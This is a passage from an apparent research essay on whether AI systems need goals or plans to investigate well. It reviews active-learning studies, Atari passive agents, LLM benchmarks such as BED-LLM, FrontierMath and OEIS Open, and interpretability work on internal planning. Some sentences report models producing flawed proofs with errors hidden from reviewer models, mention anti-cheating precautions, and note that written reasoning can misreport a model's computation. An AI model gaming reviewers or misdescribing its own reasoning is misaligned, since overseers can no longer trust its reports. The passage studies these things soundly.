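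Stanciu and Fiser (2024), in *Does active learning lead to better teaching of novel perceptual categories?*, ran the task with forty pairs of adults in Budapest, and again the choosers did better on both rules. With the harder rule, the choosers learned more from their antennas than their partners did, even though those antennas were never reliably closer to the boundary than random ones would have been. But the choosers spent an average of 44 minutes on the task and their partners 21, so some of the advantage may come from thinking about the problem for longer, which a yoked design doesn't rule out.

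In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the mismatch between the pair while teaching 95 children aged five to seven what determines how much water an object displaces. The researchers, not the children, chose every demonstration. Half the children predicted each outcome before seeing it. The others watched predictions that were presented as another child's but came from a computer model, which started with beliefs like their own and updated them by the rules of probability. The model's predictions matched those of an ideal learner with the watching child's own starting beliefs 94.6 percent of the time.

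The children who made their own predictions scored 91 percent on a test afterwards, and the children who watched scored 81 percent. On new problems the scores were 75 and 67 percent. The evidence for a difference is modest, because Brod and colleagues used one-tailed tests and the two groups' improvement from before the lesson to after it did not differ significantly. If the difference is real, making predictions themselves helps children a little even when they don't control the evidence and the other learner thinks as they do. Brod and colleagues link the benefit to a sense of autonomy, because the children who predicted reported more of it. This gives little reason to expect the same benefit in a machine.

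### When choosing makes little difference

Research on physical skills suggests caution about the size of these effects. In a typical study, people practise throwing a ball or putting, and some of them control part of the practice, such as when they receive feedback. Each of these learners is yoked to a partner who practises on the same schedule without choosing it. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) combined 52 such comparisons with 2,061 participants and found an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations for those in control. Only the published studies showed a benefit, however. After a correction for the tendency to publish significant results, the advantage fell to 0.11. The confidence interval for this figure excludes zero, but several other checks also produced trivially small estimates, and McKay and colleagues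 conclude that the evidence doesn't yet distinguish the benefit from zero.

In some of these studies, participants chose only the colour of the golf balls, which gave them no information about how to putt. The choices in a study by Tani, Olson and Newcombe (2025), *The Limits of Agency*, were similarly uninformative. Children aged four to seven watched cartoons. At one point in each story, some of them chose what happened next, such as whether a character opened a blue door or a yellow one, while the others saw a choice made in advance. About a week later, the 57 children took a surprise memory test, and the two groups did equally well. A second experiment, in which 37 children both chose and watched, also found no difference. The narrator might mention that one door led outside, but the researchers didn't tell the children that their choice would also change which objects and backgrounds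 they saw. The children were following a story and had no question to answer, so choosing gave them no chance to pick more useful evidence.

Tani and colleagues also cite a study of children aged five to eleven in which choosing improved memory for what they had seen but not for where it was. *Age-related impairments in active learning and strategic visual exploration* reports the same pattern in older adults. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, however, toddlers learned new words better when the app presented another child's choices than when they chose for themselves.

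A learner can also choose badly because she doesn't yet understand the problem. A student who never considers an antenna's angle, for example, won't design antennas to test it. MacDonald and Frank gave some people random examples and then let them design their own, and had others do the two rounds in the opposite order. Those who began with random examples improved more and designed more informative antennas. This fits the mathematical point that a ranking of tests is only as good as the predictions it is based on.

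### A passive copy of a game-playing agent

In the main machine experiments on this question, agents learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. For each situation in a game, a neural network estimates how many points each possible action will eventually bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally takes a random one, and adjusts its estimates according to what happens.

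*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) uses a design based on Held and Hein's. An active agent played the game while a passive agent, with the same kind of network and learning rule, learned from the active agent's data in the same order. The passive agent played only in tests. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than three quarters of situations on average.

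The likely reason is that the passive agent never gets to discover its own mistakes. Suppose moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 2, but an agent wrongly estimates that moving right is worth 12. If it is playing, it moves right, gets 2 points and lowers its estimate. If it is instead learning from the play of another agent that already knows left is better, it will hardly ever see a move to the right, so almost nothing in the data corrects its error, and it moves right every time when it finally plays.

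Several variations of the experiment support this explanation. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent's performance came closer to the active agent's. The researchers also copied a well-trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. Training the passive agent more often on the same data also made it worse. But the gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10 to 20 percent of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

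Another variation is directly relevant to tool AI. The researchers trained the copy only to predict the scores that followed from the frozen agent's play. Its predictions were accurate for actions that agent usually took and poor for actions it rarely took. As soon as the copy used these predictions to choose its own moves, its play collapsed. The data from the frozen agent's play had been enough for adequate predictions in familiar situations, but not for choosing actions reliably.

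These experiments used a network design from the mid-2010s and trained it on one game at a time, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to current systems. Ostrovski and colleagues also note that agents in an earlier study learned well from a fixed dataset. They suggest this was because the dataset contained 200 million steps of play, while their own passive agents drew on only the most recent million. Second-hand data can clearly produce great ability, since large language models got most of theirs by predicting text that people wrote. Ostrovski and colleagues also trained the passive network to copy the active network's estimates for all actions, including those the active network didn't take. This removed most of the gap, and in some games all of it.

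### Matching the evidence to the learner

Karnofsky's tool AI also ranks options, so it can make the same mistake as the passive agent. Suppose the agronomist asks which of twenty treatments would best protect next year's crop, and farmers have rarely used most of them. The tool has little data on those treatments, so its estimates will often be far too high or too low, and the top treatment may well rank first because the tool overestimated it. If she tries that treatment on one field and enters the result, the tool gets the correction that the passive agent never received. The data need to come from following the system's own recommendations, but a person can follow them.

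A similar arrangement could supply the match between evidence and learner that yoked students lack. The agronomist or a scaffold could rank the tests by the answering system's probabilities, much as the newsgroup program picked the posts it was least sure about. This will work only if the probabilities a system reports reflect how it will use new evidence. A system called afresh at each step has a further advantage, because an identical copy of it chose the evidence it is given.

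People in the antenna task and agents in the Atari games were learning a skill to use on many new cases, whereas the agronomist wants the answer to one question. If the possible causes fit on a short list, a system can keep a probability for each and update them all with every result, whoever ordered the test. A mismatch would matter more if the system had to generate the possible causes itself. If it were considering only salt and drought when it was shown root lesions, it might conclude only that neither explains them, much as the partner who suspected the angle learned only that he was wrong.

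These experiments suggest that a learner needs step ranking, the second sense of "goal", and that the ranking should take account of what the learner currently believes. They don't show that the learner needs a stronger goal than its partner, because the yoked students were also trying to learn the rule, and the passive agent had the same learning rule and measure of success as the active one. None of the tasks tested whether a learner needs a held plan, since students could design each antenna in response to the last result. The active Atari agent didn't even rank its actions by what it would learn from them. It was trying to score points, and its mistakes produced the data it needed.

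## Experiments that compare one-pass answers with managed investigations

Researchers now ask language models many questions like the agronomist's. An ideal experiment would compare the same model answering the same question in one pass, following a procedure someone had written in code, and directing its own investigation, with equal computation each time. None of the experiments below compares all three on equal terms. When a managed investigation does better, the reason may be its tools or its additional computation, and only some experimenters tested these separately.

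### Finding the right documents

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that test how well a system does research on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but with short answers that are easy to verify. One might ask which plant breeder trained in Lisbon, quarrelled with her first employer in print and later wrote a novel about bees. Checking a suggested name takes a few minutes, but finding it could take hundreds of searches, because no single page connects the clues.

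BrowseComp also excluded questions that ChatGPT could solve, with or without browsing, and questions that an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's web research agent, could solve. This makes the remaining questions hard, but it also makes them a poor measure of how much browsing helped those particular systems.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) separates finding the evidence from using it. Every system searches the same fixed collection, in which some documents contain the evidence and others only look relevant. *CORE* (2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, reports 100,195 web documents for 830 questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answered 14.58 percent of the questions correctly when it had to search the collection with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. When the researchers gave it the documents with the evidence, it answered 93.49 percent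 correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, reached 83.25 percent when given those documents, and more than a third of its errors occurred because the documents were too long for it to process at once.

One pass was therefore enough for nearly all the questions once the model had the evidence, even though it doesn't reason at length before answering. But the labels on the documents reflect knowledge of the answer, which no investigator has at the start. The 79-point gap shows roughly how much a better choice of documents could add for this model. A better ranking formula or a model that writes better queries might each close part of the gap, so it doesn't show what should choose the documents.

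The collection is far too large to read in one pass, so something has to choose which documents to read. *CORE* also uses a version with a collection of 553 million documents. BM25 is already a simple form of step ranking, since it ranks the documents most likely to help first, without using any model.

### Letting a formula pick the question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, gave more of the choosing to ordinary code, which calculates the expected information gain of each possible question. They used the game Twenty Questions, in which a player has twenty yes/no questions to identify a hidden target. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A language model that did not know the list asked the questions, and another language model answered them. Before each question, the program goes through four steps:

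1. It asks the model for a varied list of possible targets, checks each one against every earlier answer and discards any that conflict.
2. It asks the model for a varied set of candidate questions.
3. For each question and each remaining target, it obtains the probability that the model gives to each answer.
4. It calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the one with the highest.

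The program computes this gain as the current uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the player knew the target. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, the player is trying to identify a man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because the answer would be almost as uncertain even if the player knew who he was.

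The table shows the share of targets that the player identified. The last column is the unweighted average of the 18 results that Choudhury and colleagues report for each method, one for each combination of six models and three sets of targets.

| How the next question is chosen | GPT-4o, animals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks directly | 45% | 30% |
| Model writes out its reasoning, then asks | 62% | 40% |
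| Model picks from the program's candidate questions | 70% | 39% |
| Program picks the question that splits the targets most evenly | 83% | 55% |
| Program picks by expected information gain | 93% | 71% |
| Program picks by expected information gain, but keeps conflicting targets | 25% | 27% |

A model that chose from the program's candidate questions averaged 39 percent, while the formula averaged 71 percent. Both methods proposed questions and discarded conflicting targets in the same way, so these models were evidently poor at ranking questions. But the formula also needs a sound list of targets. When the program kept targets that conflicted with earlier answers, it did slightly worse than a model that asked its questions directly. GPT-4o regularly proposed such targets, and it did so more often as the game went on.

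The methods used different amounts of computation. With twenty possible targets and fifteen candidate questions, for example, the program would need 300 sets of probabilities before each turn, while a model that asks directly only has to write one question. The experiments also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Newer models that reason at length before answering may rank questions better.

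The model also does some of the choosing, because the code can only rank the questions that the model proposes. If the model never proposes asking whether the animal lays eggs, the formula cannot pick that question. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a similar arrangement and asks the model for up to fifteen questions at each turn, since the space of possible questions is too complex to search in full. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to ask the questions itself in the same game. Such training could move the ranking from the code into the model, much as the networks in deep adaptive design learn from simulated experiments.

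Games like this also guarantee that no single question will be enough. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (2025) has people and language models play a version of Battleship, and allows only yes/no answers because a player could otherwise ask for the coordinates of every ship. The agronomist's informants have no such restriction, so a farmer might tell her in one sentence that the seed smelled of mould.

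Choudhury and colleagues also tried a less artificial task, in which the program could ask each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions to learn their taste in films. Choosing questions by expected information gain led to better recommendations than asking the model directly. Choosing them only by how uncertain the answer was did no better than asking the model, probably because many questions about taste resemble the question about thrash metal.

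The program that plays Twenty Questions ranks possible next steps but keeps no plan. It records the answers, lists the targets that still fit them, and works out the best next question afresh each time. Its goal is written in the code, and the model only supplies suggestions and probabilities.

### Discovering a hidden rule

Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, gave seven models the harder task of finding a hidden equation. Each of the 174 equations combines three to five variables by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The model chooses values for the variables, sees the result, and has to state the equation exactly.

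The choice of settings affects what the model can learn. Suppose the hidden rule is Y = A × B + C, and setting A to 2, B to 3 and C to 1 gives 7. If the model changes only A, raising it to 3, the result goes up by 3. That is the value of B, which hints that A and B are multiplied. If it raises both A and C by 1, the result goes up by 4, and the model can't determine how much each contributed.

In the self-directed version, the model decided when to run a test, reason, propose an equation or stop. With three variables, it could try up to 19 settings. In the guided version, code set the order of these steps over at most three rounds, with up to 16 settings. The model was prompted to change one variable at a time and to think about what caused each change. A checker that had the true equation also reported whether each proposal was right.

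Without worked examples, Llama 3.3 70B found 12.6 percent of the equations on its own and 24.7 percent with guidance. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6.3 to 20.1 percent, and GPT-4o from 16.1 to 19.5. In the runs the researchers examined closely, the share of tests that changed only one variable rose from about 22 to 92 percent with guidance.

The checker makes this comparison harder to interpret, because real inquirers don't have one. The agronomist can't submit "fungus in the seed" to someone who already knows the answer. Knežević and colleagues also tested the self-directed version with only the checker added. GPT-4o then reached 19.5 percent, the same as with full guidance, so the rest of the guidance may not have helped it. Qwen2.5-32B reached 8.6 percent with the checker alone. It reached 11.5 percent with the imposed order of steps, and the full 20.1 percent when the prompts also told it how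 to choose its tests. The advice on choosing tests seems to have helped that model most.

Another condition resembles the yoked experiments in the last section. The researchers collected the readings in advance, changing one variable at a time, and the model only had to interpret them. They report consistent improvements for five of the seven models, but their figures look more mixed. Each model was tested with and without the prepared readings, given zero, one or three worked examples, which makes 21 pairs of scores. Scores were higher with the prepared readings in eight pairs, lower in eight and the same in five. Most of the differences are also within the range of chance, since the standard error of a score around 20 percent is about three points. These models apparently gained little or nothing from choosing their own tests, perhaps because they chose them so badly.

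All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best score under any condition was 28.7 percent. Still, Knežević and colleagues found a weakness that more data would not necessarily fix. After new readings, models often proposed the same equation again or adjusted a number in it when they should have abandoned the equation, so a system like this can be persistent without investigating well.

### Research mathematics

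Mathematical problems need no new evidence from the world, so they test the other reason for an investigation, which is that some answers take a long time to work out. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects, each with a definite final answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, runs the tests and leaves out two public problems.

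*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google built around its Gemini models. One model acts as a project coordinator and opens several lines of investigation, each with its own coordinator. These coordinators can search the literature, write and run programs, or pass a problem to another model that specialises in long reasoning. Ordinary code enforces some rules. For example, a model can't mark a report as finished until all the reviewers, also models, have approved it.

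For the benchmark, the developers removed the initial conversation with the user and hard-coded a single goal, to "solve the problem". The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 percent, the highest score at the time. Its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19 percent. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no earlier system had, but missed two that other systems had solved.

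But the underlying model was not giving one-pass answers, because it ran in Epoch's standard scaffold, with a Python interpreter and a limit on the text it could generate. The co-mathematician had different tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on the number of model calls. Zheng and colleagues credit its parallel investigations, enforced reviews and tools, but these all changed at once, along with the budget. The result therefore shows that the whole package works, but not which part was responsible.

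Their own set of 100 research problems gives some clues. The co-mathematician solved a problem about tilings by turning it into a logic puzzle and running a standard program on it, while Gemini on its own attempted a purely theoretical solution. The co-mathematician solved a problem in another field because it could look up the exact statement of a theorem, and a third because reviewers caught errors like those that the other models made.

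Repeated attempts can also raise a score even if the system gets no better at directing its inquiry. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems through its web app and six on Epoch's scaffold, for a total of eight different problems across the two runs. A system with no limit on model calls can make many attempts, though it still needs some way to recognise the right one.

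Recognising success is itself a problem. Zheng and colleagues found that when a model couldn't repair a flawed argument, having to satisfy reviewers sometimes led it to write a version that was still wrong but whose errors the reviewers could no longer detect. A success criterion that reviewers could check only imperfectly was enough to cause this.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, controlled the conditions better. He asked models to prove or disprove 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AlphaProof Nexus had already attempted the same conjectures with a search run by code. Its program keeps a population of unfinished proofs, picks one and has a model alter it. No formula measures how close an unfinished proof is to completion, so other models rank the drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty,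 and the program favours the highest-ranked ones.

Adamczewski instead used a simple loop in which the model decides what to do next, using a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports its remaining time and budget. With $50 for each conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 percent of them, GPT-5.5 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9 percent at a similar cost. But it mostly used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the newer models may account for much of the difference.

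Here, letting the model choose worked better than letting the program choose, the opposite of the result in Twenty Questions. One possible reason is the age of the models. Another is that the program can calculate how much a question is worth in Twenty Questions, whereas in a proof search it has to rely on models' judgement anyway. If so, code that ranks steps is most useful where someone can write down a good measure of progress.

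Adamczewski also compared different agents on a random sample of 100 conjectures, using the same model and a budget of $200 per conjecture. One version could consult 476,000 mathematics papers. Another had helper agents, a persistent memory and a to-do list. Neither did better than the simple loop, though a small benefit may not have been detectable because the standard error was about five percentage points.

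Using more computation raised scores by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. If the same rate held for Tier 4 problems, the co-mathematician would have needed nearly 800 times the computation of Gemini 3.1 Pro to gain 29 points from computation alone. The rate may well be different for those problems, but this suggests that the co-mathematician's tools and organisation contributed something.

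### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used much harder conjectures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The agents again had to write their proofs in Lean, with one attempt at each problem and a limit of $300 or 72 hours. They had the papers, helper agents, memory and to-do list from *OEIS Open*, in case newer models used them better.

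OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and one for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All five models used the same scaffold, so the scaffold can't explain why only Astra succeeded. Nobody asked the models to solve the problems in one pass, so the test doesn't measure how much the long investigation added.

Astra's display overstated its remaining budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the scaffold calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half the actual ones. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and counted only solutions under $300 at the actual prices. But the display still showed about $140 left when Astra had spent $300, and Astra might have paced its work differently with the right figure.

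They also tried larger budgets and other agent configurations. In all, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. One of the five concerned sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős suspected that the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if *n* is large enough.

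Astra solved two of the five problems in every attempt, and two others in only one attempt out of three. For one problem that it solved six times, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions contain three distinct arguments. Different runs evidently approached the same problem differently, and nothing suggests that the scaffold prescribed their approaches.

A model that fails may still have had a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier result by an OpenAI model, whose written proof took 18 pages but whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the written proof could cite. By late October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, which did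 not follow the benchmark's fixed budget or procedure, so they are weak evidence about what kind of system is needed.

### Who wrote the plan

A plan doesn't have to be in any one part of a system. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the co-mathematician a problem in group theory, and it began one line of investigation to prove the claim and another to disprove it. A coordinator model looked for counterexamples, found examples that did not quite settle the matter, and was ready to stop with a weaker result. Then a separate reviewer model noticed a method that might prove the original claim, and the coordinator switched to it. The resulting proof had a gap, which Lackenby knew how to fill.

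In the Lean experiments, the model decided each step for itself, sometimes for 15 hours or more. The results don't prove that it held a plan, though it seems natural to say so, because it might have worked out each step from the record of its earlier work, as the program does in Twenty Questions. To tell the difference, someone could give a fresh copy of the model the intermediate results without the notes about what to try next, and see whether it continues equally well. In *OEIS Open*, adding a to-do list and a persistent memory made no difference, which shows only that the model didn't need those particular aids.

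None of these tests measured whether a model had a preference about outcomes. They scored the answers, and a model with such a preference could have scored just as well as one without it. Adamczewski took precautions against cheating. His agents had no network connection, and a separate program that they couldn't access checked each proof, so altering their own copy of Lean would not have helped them. Code also ended each failed attempt when the budget or time ran out, whether or not the model had more to try.

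## Evidence of planning inside models

A system could plan several steps of an investigation in its internal calculations and show the user only the answer. Researchers could not then detect the plan from its benchmark scores or its messages. But they can record and change the numbers in a neural network's calculations, so they can look for plans there.

Researchers use "planning" for several different things. A language model working on the crop failure might settle on the word "fungus" before it writes the sentence leading up to it, in which case it represents a later part of its own output. It might compare two routes to the answer, such as testing the canal water and digging up roots. Or it might plan what to find out, for example by saving the seed test until the root results arrive. A model could choose its words in advance without doing either of the other two.

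### Reading activations and changing them

A language model passes its text through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. To probe a model, researchers train a small classifier to predict something from the activations, such as a word the model will write later. A linear probe computes the probabilities of the possible words as softmax(W**h** + **b**). Here **h** is the list of activations at one point, training the probe determines W and **b**, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities.

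A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, though counting like this takes no planning.

Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing its activations and checking the output. In patching, they copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In steering, they replace an activation vector **h** with **h** + α**v**, where **v** is a chosen direction and α sets the strength of the change. If the output changes as predicted, those activations help to cause it. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans ahead only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a suitable lead-up to it.

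### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to finish a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had split the model's activations into features, components that respond to recognisable concepts, and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a lead-up that suited "habit" instead. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

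Smaller open models show less evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In one test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which requires anticipating "accountant". The largest model usually wrote "an", while the smallest ones always wrote "a". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five when a model had failed made "an" more likely.

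On couplets, the same models planned much less. Steering the larger ones towards a new rhyme changed the last word about 40 percent of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models seem to start the second line with little planning and look back for the rhyme when the line is nearly finished.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that probing and intervention can give very different results. They tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. The other models almost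 never switched, because they kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026), which steered 23 open models on rhymes and question answering, reports planning in a wider range of models. The results may differ partly because the researchers intervened at different points in the text and counted different things as planning.

A model can write towards the rhyme "rabbit" without being uncertain about anything or needing evidence, because the rhyme is a target for its own wording. Another experiment in the Anthropic study is closer to the agronomist's work. Claude 3.5 Haiku received a description of a woman thirty weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and had to name one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The description didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of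 pregnancy, but features for it were active in the model, as were features for bile disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile disorders.

So an internal hypothesis can determine which question a model asks next, but this doesn't show that the model ranks questions by how much the answers would help. A model that simply picked symptoms typical of its leading hypothesis might ask about pain under the ribs, even though that pain is typical of both conditions and would hardly distinguish them. When the model chose to ask about chest pain in a similar case, the researchers could not tell whether it was comparing how likely the pain was under each diagnosis.

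### Looking ahead in games

Games make planning easier to study because the possible moves are known. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through lines of play, but several groups have studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy on a set of puzzles. Changing the activations on the destination square of that later move had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and reported evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves.

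A network can look ahead correctly and still make the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead worked much as it did in puzzles the network solved. In 97 percent of these positions, the part of the network that predicts the game's result gave better odds after the winning move than after the move the network chose. The late layers had shifted towards safe play, and many of the winning moves were sacrifices. Steering the network away from safe play restored the winning move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

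The other main test case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers studied a network that had learned the game by trial and reward, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that changing the network's internal predictions of where boxes would go also changed where it pushed them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels with a short route and a long route to the boxes. The agent normally took the short one. When they changed its activations so that its internal plan marked the short route's squares as ones it would never enter and pointed it onto the long route, it solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99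 percent of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. When they pushed the activations in random directions, it did so in about 30 percent.

These interventions show that the network has a plan and acts on it, but the evidence that it compares plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues saw the decoded plan change while the network was computing. In some levels, the plan first sent a box along an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer route that worked. Plans also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving. But Bush and colleagues call their evidence of plan evaluation qualitative, and the 2024 study looked for a mechanism that compares plans and did not find one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced how some parts of the network represent moves in the near and more distant future.

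Everything in a Sokoban level is visible, so the network plans what to do, and the only thing to find out is which moves will work. That makes a level more like a theorem than like the crop failure. Bush and colleagues also reapplied part of their change at every step, so their experiment doesn't show how long the agent would stick to a plan without further intervention.

### What written reasoning can show

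Models trained to reason write out long working before they answer, and this working often reads like an investigation. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared 100 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with 100 answers from GPT-4o. It reports that reasoning models tend to try several approaches, test hypotheses on examples and return to earlier steps, while ordinary models proceed more linearly. These findings describe what the models write, and a sentence such as "let me check the seed first" might have no effect on what comes next.

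Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested which sentences do have an effect. They took twenty traces by a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard maths problems. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that in the second set the model wrote something else in its place. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning. The importance of a sentence is the divergence between the two sets of final answers,

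D = Σₐ p(a | replaced) log₂ [ p(a | replaced) / p(a | kept) ].

Suppose 80 percent of runs answer 19 when the sentence stays, and 30 percent do when the model replaces it. All other runs answer 20. The divergence is then 0.84 bits. If replacing the sentence didn't change the share of runs giving each answer, the divergence would be zero.

Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or abandon an approach were more important on average than calculations or recalled facts. In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. The number is 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. Earlier studies had measured a sentence's importance by stopping the model right after it and making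 the model answer. That method gives calculations the most weight and misses the importance of the decision to convert, which only helps later in the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also found that many influential sentences were planning or self-reflective, using a measure of how much attention they receive from later sentences.

These experiments provide causal evidence that a written plan steers what follows, because they involve changing the text and observing the result. Bogdan and colleagues got their main results from one model on a few problems, chosen because the model solved them only some of the time, but they also applied their methods to other reasoning models. A written plan differs from one hidden in the activations. It is in a trace that the model rereads as it writes, much as the agronomist might consult her notebook, so a person or a scaffold could read, edit or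 delete the plan.

Traces are imperfect evidence of the calculation behind them. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its activations showed two parallel processes, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit. The model had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, separately from learning to add. A plan that a model announces could be just as unreliable as evidence of what it is computing.

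Traces can also make a model seem to compare alternatives more than it does. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters. In 84 to 89 percent of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average before stopping. A model that writes "wait" and starts again is often rechecking the same result. It may still be comparing methods, because the study covered only what happens after a model proposes an answer, and a model can abandon an approach before then.

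They also intervened on the decision to stop. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, and used the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations as a steering direction. Steering the model towards confidence partway through a trace removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, while steering it the other way added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed. These models therefore contain something like a standard for settling the question, which helps determine when they stop.

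Some models reason without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer to a multiple-choice question was leading at each internal step. In 32 percent of cases, one answer led for at least three steps before another replaced it for good. In 72 percent of these cases, compared with 25 percent expected by chance, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question in wording or meaning. Accuracy was higher in cases with a reversal. These reversals are probably the clearest sign of a model weighing alternatives internally, but the study was observational, so it doesn't show what caused them.

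None of these experiments altered a hidden plan for an investigation and then checked whether the later steps changed. The diagnosis case involved only one question, and the maths experiments altered written plans. Researchers could run this test on the crop system by finding activations that predict a request for leftover seed two steps later and changing them before the root results arrive.

### Whether an internal plan is a goal

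If a model kept a plan about what to find out and revised it as results came in, that plan would be a goal in the sense of a held plan. Comparing routes by how well they lead to an answer would be step ranking. Philosophers who define intentions by their function, such as Daniel Friedman, could reasonably say that the Sokoban network has something close to an intention. The network forms a plan, appears to revise it when it won't work, and acts on it. Changing the plan changes the network's behaviour, as one would expect if the plan were guiding it.

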